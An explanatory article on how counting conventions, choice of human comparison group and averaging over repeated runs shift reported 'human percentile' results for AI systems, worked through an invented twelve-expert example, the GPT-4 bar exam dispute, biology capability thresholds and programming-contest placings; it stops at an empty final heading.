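# How percentile-rank conventions change "human percentile" results for AI systems when the human group is small

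## What a human-percentile claim says

A human-percentile claim ranks an AI system's test score against the scores of people who took the same test. "The model scored at the 83rd percentile of experts" means, roughly, that it did better than 83 percent of them. The practice comes from educational testing, where candidates learn little from a raw score without knowing how others did. Raw scores for AI systems are hard to interpret for the same reason. An accuracy of 36 percent may be poor or remarkable, depending on how specialists do on the same questions.

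Some reports state a percentile directly. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for capabilities relevant to biological misuse, placed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" of human experts on a virology test, meaning that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Other reports use the median, which is the 50th percentile. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts a newer OpenAI model far above the median expert on a set of biology tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, uses 33 percent accuracy as its reference point on a molecular biology test. According to SecureBio, that is higher than the median expert's score.

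All of this looks like simple counting, and with thousands of test-takers it nearly is. With a dozen it is not.

### Twelve experts and one model

In this invented example, twelve experts took a test. The table lists their scores in percent correct, from lowest to highest.

| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x(k) | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 41 | 46 |

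A model takes the same test as the twelve experts and scores 36, which is higher than ten of them and lower than the two who scored 41 and 46. One evaluator divides ten by twelve and reports the 83rd percentile. A second adds the model to the group, because candidates normally belong to the group they are ranked in, and divides ten by thirteen to get the 77th percentile. A third also uses thirteen but counts everyone who scored 36 or less, including the model, and gets eleven thirteenths, or the 85th percentile. All three calculations are correct and use the same scores, but the model could be reported as in the top 23 percent or the top 15 percent, depending on the convention.

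The *reference group* is the group of people whose scores an evaluator compares with the AI system's score, and n is the number of people in it, here 12. The k-th lowest score in the group is its k-th *order statistic*, written x(k). The lowest score is x(1) = 12, and the highest is x(12) = 46. Two experts scored 25, so x(6) and x(7) are both 25.

The model's 36 falls between x(10) and x(11), and that position is all that a simple count of people beaten takes from the data. A model with a score of 35 would get the same percentile as this one. So would a model with 40, although it answered noticeably more questions correctly. Two more points, from 40 to 42, would carry it past another expert and lift the result by eight points at once. (Two kinds of percentage are in play here, which is a standing source of confusion: the scores are percentages of questions, while the percentile is a percentage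 of people.)

### Two operations under one name

The word "percentile" is used for two calculations that run in opposite directions. A *percentile rank* is the percentage of the group that a given score beats. The 77, 83 and 85 above are all percentile ranks. A *percentile score* is the score at a given percentage point in the group, say 80, and is in the same units as the test. "The model scored at the 83rd percentile" reports a rank, while "The model exceeded the 80th-percentile expert" compares the model's score with a percentile score that someone first had to calculate from the group.

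The Math Doctors' *Three Meanings of “Percentile”*, an article on a mathematics question-and-answer site, distinguishes three uses of the word. A score *is* a percentile when it marks a chosen percentage, and it is *at* a percentile when someone has computed its rank. People also describe a score as *in* a percentile, as if the group were divided into a hundred equal parts. This last usage makes little sense for a small group, since twelve people would leave at least 88 of the hundred parts empty.

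In a finite group, the score at a given percentile often has a different percentile rank. Downey's *What is a percentile rank?* gives the example of a class of 48 test scores whose median, the 50th percentile, is 14. Downey counts the people who scored 14 or less and gets a percentile rank of 54 percent, because the count includes all eight people who scored exactly 14.

Repeated scores are not the only cause. In the twelve-expert example there is a gap between 34 and 41 with nobody in it, and the model landed there. One textbook formula finds the 80th-percentile score by multiplying 0.80 by n + 1, which gives position 10.4, and then going four tenths of the way from x(10) to x(11):

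34 + 0.4 × (41 − 34) = 36.8

The model's score of 36 beats 83 percent of the experts but falls short of the 80th percentile. Both statements are correct because the rank depends only on how many people scored below the model, whereas the formula interpolates evenly between 34 and the next expert's score, which puts the 80th percentile some way above 34. Other common formulas put the 80th percentile of these twelve people at 34 or a little lower, and by those formulas the model exceeds it.

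Reports sometimes give the mean human score in place of a percentile, but a mean is neither a percentile rank nor a percentile score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the median expert score for its first biology test and the mean for its second. Among the twelve experts, the median is 25 and the mean is 26.3, because the two highest scores pull the mean up. A model that scored 26 would beat seven of the twelve experts but fall below their mean.

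### Steps of one person

A model can only beat a whole number of people, so the observed share of the group that it beats moves in steps of 1/n, where n is the size of the group. For twelve people, each step is 8.3 percentage points, and the only possible shares are 0, 8.3, 16.7 and so on up to 100 percent. For 36 people the step is 2.8 points, and for a thousand it is 0.1.

In a small group, most whole-number percentiles don't correspond to any person. Eighty percent of twelve experts is 9.6 people. Nine experts make 75 percent and ten make 83.3 percent, so any statement about the 80th percentile of this group depends on a rule for filling the gap between them. The model could not have placed at the 82nd or 84th percentile either, so "83rd percentile" wrongly suggests a measurement precise to about one point. If the expert who scored 34 had scored 37, the model's share would have dropped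 from 83 percent to 75 percent without any change in the model.

This problem rarely arises in educational testing. The Math Doctors say it affects small "toy" data sets and goes away with something like 30,000 scores on a standardised test. To check this with a larger version of the twelve-expert example, suppose a model beats 833 of 1,000 people and ties with none. Dividing 833 by 1,000 gives 83.3 percent. Adding the model to the group gives 83.2 percent, or 83.3 if the model is also counted among those at or below its score. The results now differ by at most a tenth of a point, down from eight points with twelve experts.

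There is no agreed rule for calculating percentiles in a small group. Lane writes in *Percentiles*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, that there is "no universally accepted definition of a percentile". His three definitions put the 25th percentile of the same eight test scores at 5, 5.5 and 7.

### Why two claims about the same model can differ

The choice of rule, called the *convention*, is one of three reasons why two evaluators may give the same model different percentiles, and it is the easiest to deal with. A reader who has the twelve scores can recompute the result under another convention in a minute, and knowing the convention is at least enough to tell what the number means. When scores are distinct, the convention's effect is inversely proportional to the size of the group.

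The *choice of people* affects the percentile rank separately from the convention. Suppose the five lowest scorers among the twelve are students, and an evaluator decides to compare the model only with fully trained specialists. Seven people remain, the model beats five of them, and its percentile rank falls from 83 to 71. A larger group would not have solved this, because testing a thousand students would only show more precisely how the model compares with students. Real evaluations involve such decisions. On a test called World Class Biology, SecureBio reported the 100th percentile for the GPT-5.5 version, although one expert, who had answered only two questions, had not scored below the model. Excluding that expert is easy to defend, but it is still a decision about who belongs in the reference group, and including them brings the share beaten below 100 percent.

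Chance also affects the percentile. Twelve experts usually represent a much larger population, such as all virologists with laboratory experience, and another twelve from that population would have produced different scores. If a model beats exactly 80 percent of the population, the probability that it beats all of twelve randomly drawn experts is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7 percent. About one time in five, it would beat eight or fewer, and the evaluator would report the 67th percentile or lower. With a thousand experts, the observed share would nearly always be within about two and a half points of 80. The effect of chance shrinks as the group grows, but much more slowly than the effect of the convention, because halving the effect of chance takes four times as many people.

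In the twelve-expert example, chance in which experts are sampled can easily move the result further than any counting rule. This is a fair reason to ignore conventions for a loose statement such as "better than most experts". But evaluators can choose the rule, unlike the outcome of the sampling. If they don't state it, a reader comparing two models, or the same model in two reports, cannot tell whether a difference comes from performance or from the counting rule.

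### Percentiles as thresholds

This matters more when a decision depends on the number. Some developers use a percentile score from a small group of experts as a threshold when they judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests used to judge whether the model had reached the level in biology that the company calls High, at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known severe biological threat. On three of the four tests, the threshold is the 80th-percentile score of a group of experts, and the groups have 12, 19 and 36 members.

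OpenAI calls these bars "indicative thresholds" and also considers expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful help out of the model), outside evaluators and laboratory studies. Still, it cited the model's position relative to the bars as part of its reason for treating the model as High. On the test with twelve experts, Astra scored about twelve points above the bar, so moving the bar by a point or two would not have changed that result. By contrast, the invented model, which scored 36, passes if the twelve experts' 80th-percentile score is 34 and fails if it is 36.8.

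## Deciding which people and which model score to compare

Before calculating a percentile, an evaluator has to choose whose scores to use and which of the model's scores to rank among them. Either choice can move the percentile by tens of points. The best-documented dispute over these choices was about which people to compare the model with, and it began with OpenAI's GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

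When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored about 298, well above the most common pass mark of 270. OpenAI described its percentile estimates as conservative, and news outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the bar exam percentile.

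In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. OpenAI had explained how it arrived at its percentiles for other exams, but none of the sources it cited covered the bar exam. The only lead was a footnote in an early draft by the researchers who had run the simulated exam, where they wrote that a percentile chart from a recent sitting would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so people rely on charts that Illinois issued until 2019 for its own similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

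February is an odd month to choose because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, and the median score in the charts is about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. The same GPT-4 score ranks at the 68th percentile on the most recent July chart, from 2018.

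July candidates include repeaters too, about 23 percent nationally, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates and then among only those who passed. The table shows his percentiles for the whole exam and for each half.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
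| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Changing the comparison group lowered GPT-4's overall percentile from 90 to 45, and its essay percentile from comfortably above average to near the bottom. The counting convention, which nobody in this dispute disagreed about, had a much smaller effect. With the 710 people who sat the Illinois exam in February 2021, adding GPT-4 to the group would have changed its percentile rank by less than 0.2 points.

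### How solid the lower figures are

The last two rows of the table are estimates from a model of the scores, because no public data cover those groups directly. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Official figures put their mean at 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essay half to match, so he doubled this to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. If x is the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of people who failed, the standard deviation is

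σ = (x − μ) / z

About 62 percent of the resulting distribution lies below GPT-4's score. For the candidates who passed, he removed every score below 270 and counted again. A reader can check that step by hand. Some 31 percent of first-time candidates fall below 270, which leaves 69 percent, and GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31 of those 69, or 45 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, which is the figure in its own table for a score of 300.)

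The overall estimates seem fairly robust. In the working paper, Martínez (2023) put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-time candidates, and an earlier version of the analysis took the spread from Illinois data instead of New York's. The essay figure of 15 is less reliable because he removed everyone with an essay score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. The exam has no separate pass mark for essays, and a strong multiple-choice score can make up for a weak essay score. Some successful candidates therefore wrote worse essays than GPT-4 and are missing from the comparison, so the true figure is probably a few points higher. Martínez himself calls the assumption implausible, though he expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to offset each other.

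The essay score is also open to some doubt. Two of the researchers who ran the exam, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with sample good answers from past candidates. They had no official grading guidelines and knew that GPT-4 had written the essays. However, outside lawyers who graded a blinded sample gave marks at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the graders were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essay percentile among first-time candidates would be 24 instead of 42.

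In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the original researchers Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito rejected the correction, standing by the 90th percentile and calling it conservative. They said they had discarded some high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. The first reason concerns the model's score, which Martínez had accepted for the sake of argument. The second is no reason to prefer the February chart to the July one, since both date from before the pandemic. Neither addresses the large share of repeaters in February.

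The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is better supported than the claim about its percentile, because passing doesn't depend on a reference group. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, the final version of the study by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), gives a total score of 297 and compares it with pass marks that range from 260 to 273, depending on the state. Martínez agreed that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong to overturn that conclusion.

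### Choosing the people

The right row of the table depends on what the percentile is for. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring a comparison with first-time candidates in general, or with those who passed if the figure is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. The February group is the hardest to defend, because most of its members had failed the exam a few months earlier, and few readers would assume that when they see "top 10 percent of test-takers."

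Comparing a model only with people who passed, though, selects people by the same score that the evaluator is about to rank. A candidate who scores exactly 270 has passed the bar exam and beats 31 percent of first-time candidates, but is at the 0th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4's essay percentile fell so far because its score of 140 was only five points above the assumed cut-off of 135, so removing everyone below the cut-off removed most of the people it had beaten. Counting only people who finished a test can have a similar effect if weaker test-takers are more likely to give up.

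It is safer to select people by something other than their score, such as a licence or years of laboratory work, and to choose that criterion before anyone sees the results. An evaluator who sees the scores first can nearly always find a plausible reason to drop a few people with the highest or lowest scores.

Narrowing a small comparison group also makes the percentile coarser. In the twelve-expert example, restricting the comparison to seven fully trained specialists makes it more relevant, but each person then accounts for 14.3 percentage points instead of 8.3. This effect is negligible for the bar exam, where thousands of candidates remain after repeaters are excluded.

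### One model, several scores

A person usually takes a test once, but an evaluator can give it to a language model any number of times. The model's score varies from run to run because it normally generates its answers with some randomness. Suppose a model takes the invented test three times and scores 19, 36 and 50. The twelve experts' scores are still 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 25, 28, 30, 34, 41 and 46.

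| Model's score | Experts beaten | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 of 12 | 25.0 |
| 36 | 10 of 12 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 12 of 12 | 100.0 |

Three evaluators use the same experts, the same three runs and the same counting rule, but report different results. The first averages the three percentile ranks and reports 69.4. The second averages the three scores and gets 35, which is higher than the scores of ten experts, or 83.3 percent of the group. The third reports only the best run, which has a percentile rank of 100.

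The first two results differ because equal changes in score don't produce equal changes in percentile rank. When the model's score falls from 36 to 19, it loses 17 points and beats seven fewer experts. When its score rises from 36 to 50, it gains 14 points but beats only two more experts, because only two were left to beat. The good run therefore nearly makes up for the bad one if the evaluator averages scores, but falls far short if the evaluator averages ranks.

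To put it in symbols, write R(s) for the percentile rank of a score s. The two calculations are then

average rank = [R(19) + R(36) + R(50)] / 3 = 69.4

rank of the average = R([19 + 36 + 50] / 3) = R(35) = 83.3

The average of the runs' percentile ranks and the percentile rank of their average score are guaranteed to match only if R is a straight line over the range of the model's scores. R is a step function that rises quickly where the experts' scores are close together, slowly where they are far apart, and not at all above 46. If the best run had scored 90 instead of 50, the average rank would still be 69.4, because a run scoring 50 already beats all twelve experts. The average score would rise to 48.3, and its percentile rank would be 100.

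Ranking a model's average score doesn't always give a higher result than averaging the ranks of its runs. A weak model with runs of 13, 14 and 26 beats one, one and seven experts, for an average percentile rank of 25. Its average score of 17.7 beats only two experts, for a percentile rank of 16.7. When human scores bunch in the middle, averaging the model's scores first tends to raise the rank of erratic models that are above most people and lower the rank of those that are below most people.

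### When each figure makes sense

The average rank is the chance that a randomly chosen run beats a randomly chosen expert. Three runs and twelve experts make 36 possible pairings, and the model wins 3 + 10 + 12 = 25 of them, or 69.4 percent. This figure suits someone who will use the model once and wants to know how it compares with asking one of the experts.

Ranking the model's average score makes sense when the runs are repeated measurements of a single ability and the score itself is what matters. For example, a laboratory that will ask the model thousands of questions cares about the total number it gets right, so good runs can offset bad ones. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because each expert's score comes from one attempt and includes that day's luck, while averaging removes most of the luck from the model's score. This matters most at the top of the group, where the highest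 human score is probably partly due to luck.

The best run is informative when a user can try repeatedly and recognise the best answer. It can also be the right choice when an evaluator is looking for a dangerous ability and one success would be enough to do harm. As a general measure of skill, it overstates the model's ability. If a model's runs score like randomly chosen experts, then among eight of its runs and one expert's score, each of the nine is equally likely to be the highest. The expert would have the highest score only one time in nine, so the best of the eight runs would, on average, rank at the 89th percentile.

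Evaluators face the same choice when they vary a model's instructions. In their final study, Katz and Bommarito's team reported average scores over repeated runs of the multiple-choice questions. They noted that the headline result of 50.3 percent in their earlier work on GPT-3.5 came from the best combination of prompt and settings, while the averages were between 42 and 46 percent. For the essays, they gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately because they had found that this produced more detailed answers.

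Martínez measured how much such differences can matter. He repeated the multiple-choice test with GPT-4 and got 75.6 percent accuracy, almost exactly the original 75.7. He then found that GPT-4 scored 70.9 percent when simply asked to answer each question and 79.5 percent when given carefully tailored instructions with worked examples. Those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates, and at the 48th and 82nd among those who passed.

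### Claude Mythos Preview and 57 people

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) includes a biology evaluation that compares the model's average score over several runs with percentiles of a human group. Anthropic ran the evaluation with Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people who apply machine learning to biology, drawn from what Anthropic calls "the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market".

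Participants receive a small set of RNA sequences with an experimental measurement for each, and very little information about what the measurement represents. In the first task, they predict the measurements for more sequences and are scored by the rank correlation between their predictions and the true values. In the second, they design new sequences with the highest possible value and are scored by the value of their best one. People were told to spend at most two to three hours. Each model had a two-hour budget for using its tools and made eight independent attempts.

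Before the comparison, Anthropic set two benchmarks for the model's mean performance: the 75th percentile of the human participants and the top participant's score. Mythos Preview's mean exceeded the 75th percentile on both tasks but did not exceed the top participant's score on either. On the prediction task, it also exceeded the 90th-percentile human score. Anthropic concluded that the model could match the top performers in the US labour market on a comparable task.

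In that part of the card, Anthropic doesn't state its counting rule or the formula behind the 75th percentile, but with 57 people this matters little. The textbook formula that gave 36.8 for the twelve experts' 80th percentile puts this group's 75th percentile at position 0.75 × 58 = 43.5, halfway between the 43rd- and 44th-lowest scores. Other common formulas give a position within one person of that. Whichever Anthropic used, at most about 14 participants did better than Mythos Preview on the design task, and at most about six did better on the prediction task. "Top performers" fits the prediction result better than the design result.

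The use of the mean matters more. Comparing a mean score with a human percentile ranks the average score, which can give a different result from averaging the ranks. In the twelve-expert example, the 75th percentile is 33 under the textbook formula. The model with runs of 19, 36 and 50 has a mean of 35, so it exceeds that threshold, although its average percentile rank is only 69.4. Mythos Preview was less erratic, with none of its eight runs below the human median on either task. Even so, its average percentile rank could be noticeably lower or higher than the rank of its mean, and readers would need the individual scores of the 57 people to calculate the difference.

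The choice of people may skew the percentile here too, but in the opposite direction from the bar exam. If the participants really are at the top of their field, a percentile among them understates how the model would rank in the whole field. On the other hand, some of them took the test as early as 2018, presumably with the software of the time.

Anthropic used the evaluation with the same 57 people again in its cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both exceeded the 75th-percentile benchmark on both tasks, and Mythos 5.1 again exceeded the 90th-percentile human score for prediction. Anthropic also reported that one of the eight Mythos 5.1 runs beat the top human participant on that task.

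That single run did not meet the second benchmark, which applies to the mean. With eight runs and 57 people, the model would have a probability of 8/65, or about 12 percent, of getting the highest score even if its runs were no better than the participants. A mean above the 90th percentile is much harder to reach by luck, so it is stronger evidence than a single top score.

By July, Anthropic had found two new measures that separated recent models better: accuracy on the top 5 percent of sequences, and the median value of all a model's designs instead of the value of the best one. It reported both but left the human benchmarks on the original scores, partly to match how the participants' work had been "incentivized and evaluated". People judged by their best sequence have little reason to make the others good, so comparing their median design with a model's would penalise them for following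 the rules. In another version, Anthropic gave the models eight earlier attempts, with their scores, and 24 hours to improve on them. It did not compare those results with the human scores, because the participants had never seen anyone else's attempts.

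## Counting how many people the model beat

A model's percentile rank in a reference group of n people depends on n, B (the number of people who scored below the model) and E (the number who scored the same). In the invented twelve-expert example, the model that scores 36 has B = 10 and E = 0.

There are three common counting rules. Each gives a fraction, which the evaluator multiplies by 100:

- below rule: B / n
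- at-or-below rule: (B + E) / n
- midpoint rule: (B + E/2) / n

The below rule gives the share of the experts whom the model beat. The at-or-below rule gives the share who did no better than the model. The midpoint rule gives the model's chance of beating a randomly chosen expert if a coin toss settles every tie. A score of 36 ties with nobody, so all three rules give 10/12, or 83.3 percent. The rules differ only when E is above zero, but the differences are large when many experts share the model's score.

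### Adding the model to the group

The evaluators who divided by thirteen in the opening example used a *pooled count*, which ranks the model among n + 1 scores. The three rules then disagree even if the model ties with no expert, because it always ties with itself:

- pooled, below: B / (n + 1) = 10/13 = 76.9 percent
- pooled, midpoint: (B + ½) / (n + 1) = 10.5/13 = 80.8 percent
- pooled, at or below: (B + 1) / (n + 1) = 11/13 = 84.6 percent

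The below rule doesn't count the model's own score, so a model that beats all twelve experts reaches only 12/13, or 92.3 percent. The at-or-below rule counts that score in full, so a model that loses to every expert still gets 7.7 percent. The midpoint rule counts it as half, which gives a range of 3.8 to 96.2 percent. This rule suits an organiser who wants to rank a whole field, because the thirteen percentile ranks then average exactly 50. In this example, they average 45.6 under the below rule and 54.4 under the at-or-below rule.

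Downey prefers the at-or-below rule because it matches most statistical software, and thinks the midpoint figure should have a different name. The at-or-below rule is reasonable for a student, who belongs to the class being ranked, but an AI system doesn't belong to the population of virologists. A reader who sees "85th percentile of experts" will assume that the system beat about 85 percent of them, when it beat 83 percent.

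Pooling also makes the result depend on how many AI systems the evaluator adds, even when the experts' scores stay the same. If a second model joins the thirteen and scores 50, the first model's rank under the below rule drops from 76.9 to 71.4 percent (10/14). If it scores 19 instead, the first model's rank rises to 78.6 percent.

Something similar could happen with the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the twelve problems and would have ranked second among the university teams. But an OpenAI system solved all twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Gemini would rank third if both systems were included in the standings, even though only one university team did better.

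### What spreadsheets and SciPy calculate

Many evaluators use a built-in function instead of writing out a formula. Excel has two for percentile ranks, and they give different answers. Microsoft's *PERCENTRANK.INC function* illustrates the inclusive version with ten numbers, three of them below the value of interest and six above it. The result is 3/(3 + 6), or 0.333. The value's own entry drops out of the count, so the function gives the share of the *other* entries that it beats. For the k-th lowest of n different scores, this is

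(k − 1) / (n − 1)

The lowest score gets 0 and the highest gets 100 percent.

The exclusive version uses

k / (n + 1)

Microsoft's *PERCENTRANK.EXC function* divides a number's rank, counted from the lowest, by n + 1, where n is the size of the group. The seventh-lowest of nine numbers therefore gets 7/10, and no score can get 0 or 100 percent. The Math Doctors quote the same formula from a statistics handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The formula uses n + 1 because the group may be a sample. If someone draws n people at random from a large population, the share of the population below the k-th lowest of them is k/(n + 1) on average.

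Nobody in the twelve-expert example scored 36, so both functions interpolate between the neighbouring scores, 34 and 41. The model is two sevenths of the way from one to the other, which gives

PERCENTRANK.INC: 9/11 + 2/7 × (10/11 − 9/11) = 84.4 percent

PERCENTRANK.EXC: 10/13 + 2/7 × (11/13 − 10/13) = 79.1 percent

If the model scores 40 instead of 36, interpolation with PERCENTRANK.INC raises its result to 89.6, while a simple count gives the same result for both scores. Interpolation also needs experts' scores on either side of the model's, so neither function can rank a model that scored above 46.

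An evaluator can avoid interpolation by including the model's score in the column that Excel searches. PERCENTRANK.INC then gives 10/12, or 83.3 percent, the same as the below rule with the model outside the group. PERCENTRANK.EXC gives 11/14, or 78.6. A selection that is one cell longer has changed both results. (Anyone trying to reproduce a published figure to the last digit should also know that Excel cuts the result off at three digits by default, without rounding. One of Microsoft's examples shows 5/9 as 0.555.)

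The percentileofscore function in SciPy, a scientific library for Python, has four options. "Strict" is the below rule, "weak" is the at-or-below rule, and "mean" is the average of the two, which is the midpoint rule. The default, "rank", averages the positions of all the matching scores. When the evaluator compares 36 with the twelve experts, all four options give 83.3 percent. If the list also contains the model's score, "strict" gives 76.9 percent, "mean" gives 80.8 percent, and "weak" and "rank" both give 84.6 percent.

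In *python scipy stats percentilofscore*, a question on a programming forum, Strimpel wanted to rank the fourth-lowest of ten numbers. SciPy gave 30, 35 or 40 percent, depending on the option, while Excel gave 33.3 percent. SciPy included the number itself in the denominator and counted 3, 3.5 or 4 out of 10. Excel left it out and counted 3 out of 9.

SciPy's developers had discussed the problem while designing the function. In the SciPy-dev mailing-list message *percentileofscore*, one of them compared five definitions on scores that occur once, several times or not at all in the comparison list. An AI system's score usually doesn't occur in that list unless the evaluator adds it.

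### Estimating the share of all experts

Most of these figures describe only the people who took the test. An evaluator may instead want to know how likely the model is to beat another expert from the same population. One standard estimate, called Laplace's rule of succession, is

(B + 1) / (n + 2) = 11/14 = 78.6 percent

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary experts, one who loses to the model and one who beats it. This pulls the result towards 50 percent. A model that beats all twelve experts gets 92.9 percent, which is a more sensible estimate for the whole profession than 100 percent because an expert outside the group could still do better.

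The formula assumes that, before the test, the model was equally likely to beat any share of the population from 0 to 100 percent. This amounts to treating its score as one more random draw from the experts' scores, which is why PERCENTRANK.EXC gives the same 78.6 when the model is in the list. The assumption is debatable, because an evaluator who knows that similar models usually beat most experts has good reason to expect a higher share beforehand and would get a higher estimate. The formula also assumes that the twelve people resemble a random sample of the profession, which may not be true of volunteers.

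### The same standing in larger groups

The table shows the result under each method for the twelve experts and for invented groups of 120 and 1,200. The model beats the same share of each group and ties with nobody. For the Excel functions, the list never includes the model's score, which is always two sevenths of the way between its neighbours.

| Method | 10 of 12 beaten | 100 of 120 beaten | 1,000 of 1,200 beaten |
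|---|---|---|---|
| Model outside the group, any of the three rules | 83.3 | 83.33 | 83.33 |
| Pooled, below | 76.9 | 82.64 | 83.26 |
| Pooled, midpoint | 80.8 | 83.06 | 83.31 |
| Pooled, at or below | 84.6 | 83.47 | 83.35 |
| PERCENTRANK.INC | 84.4 | 83.43 | 83.34 |
| PERCENTRANK.EXC | 79.1 | 82.88 | 83.29 |
| (B + 1) / (n + 2) | 78.6 | 82.79 | 83.28 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 7.7 percentage points for twelve people, 0.83 for 120 and 0.08 for 1,200. In each column the difference equals 1/(n + 1), the weight of one entrant when the model is pooled with the n people. A reader who knows the group's size but not the method can therefore treat the published figure as uncertain by about one person.

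### Contest placings

If an AI system places r-th in a field of N entrants with no ties, N − r entrants finished below it. Reports convert this placing into a percentile rank in several ways. The table applies three of them to the model that scored 36, which would place third if added to the twelve experts (N = 13).

| Conversion | What it gives when N includes the AI | Third of 13 |
|---|---|---|
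| (N − r) / N | Share of the whole field that finished below the AI | 76.9 |
| (N − r) / (N − 1) | Share of the humans who finished below the AI | 83.3 |
| "Top r/N" | The AI and everyone above it, as a share of the field | top 23.1 |

The usual mistake is to take the model's rank from standings that include the AI but take N from a list of humans only. The third-place model then gets (12 − 3)/12, or 75 percent, which counts nine experts beaten instead of ten. With the same mistake, a model that beat all twelve experts would get 91.7 percent, and one that lost to all of them would place thirteenth and get minus 8.3 percent.

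The convention hardly affects the result for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu, who said the company's system came sixth, behind only five of the 330 human participants. It therefore beat 325 of them, or 98.48 percent. A pooled count gives 325/331 = 98.19 percent under the below rule and 326/331 = 98.49 percent under the at-or-below rule. The mistaken calculation, (330 − 6)/330, gives 98.18 percent. All four results agree with the published figure, the 98th percentile.

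Other reports give only the share of people who did better. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 26 of the 630 competitors at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad outscored OpenAI's system, which got 35 points out of 42. Under the at-or-below rule, the system's percentile is therefore 604/630, or 95.9 percent. The below rule also excludes any students who scored exactly 35, so calculating it requires knowing how many did.

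The AtCoder World Tour Finals are much smaller. AtCoder (2025) listed twelve human finalists for the 2025 heuristic division, in which contestants spend ten hours looking for the best solution to an open-ended problem. OpenAI's model came second. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the winner, Przemysław Dębiak, beat eleven other people and the model. The field therefore had thirteen entrants, and the model beat eleven of the twelve humans.

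The model beat 11 of the 12 humans, or 91.7 percent. Pooling the model with the humans gives 84.6 percent under the below rule and 92.3 percent under the at-or-below rule. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) links to two sets of detailed standings, one with OpenAI and one without. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* put the model second in a field of twelve, ahead of ten other human finalists, apparently missing one person. A reader would calculate 10/12, or 83.3 percent, from that description. The same second place can therefore be reported as anything from the 83rd to the 92nd percentile. OpenAI called it the first known top-three finish by an AI model in a major programming or mathematics contest, and the top three in a field of thirteen are 23 percent of the entrants.

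In 2026, OpenAI's system also entered the algorithm division, where contestants need exact solutions to mathematical problems. It solved all five problems and beat all twelve humans, according to Understanding AI. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) describes the AI's entry as an exhibition match, with an extra prize for a human who comes first and also defeats the AI. Counting the AI in the standings therefore moves the best human from first to second.

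| Contest and placing | Humans beaten | AI outside the group | Pooled, below | Pooled, at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informatics Olympiad 2025, sixth | 325 of 330 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025, second | 11 of 12 | 91.7 | 84.6 | 92.3 |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026, first | 12 of 12 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

The two AtCoder finals tested different skills, but people will compare them. Someone who takes the 2025 figure from the last column and the 2026 figure from the column before it gets 92.3 both times, so second place in 2025 looks the same as first place in 2026.

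A placing also does not show the margin. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that the 2025 winner beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5 percent, with 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. In 2026, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. Both gaps count as one place. Where scores cluster, a small difference in score can instead produce a large difference in rank. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning work, reports that in a competition on English text, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th.

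### HumanRank and similar measures

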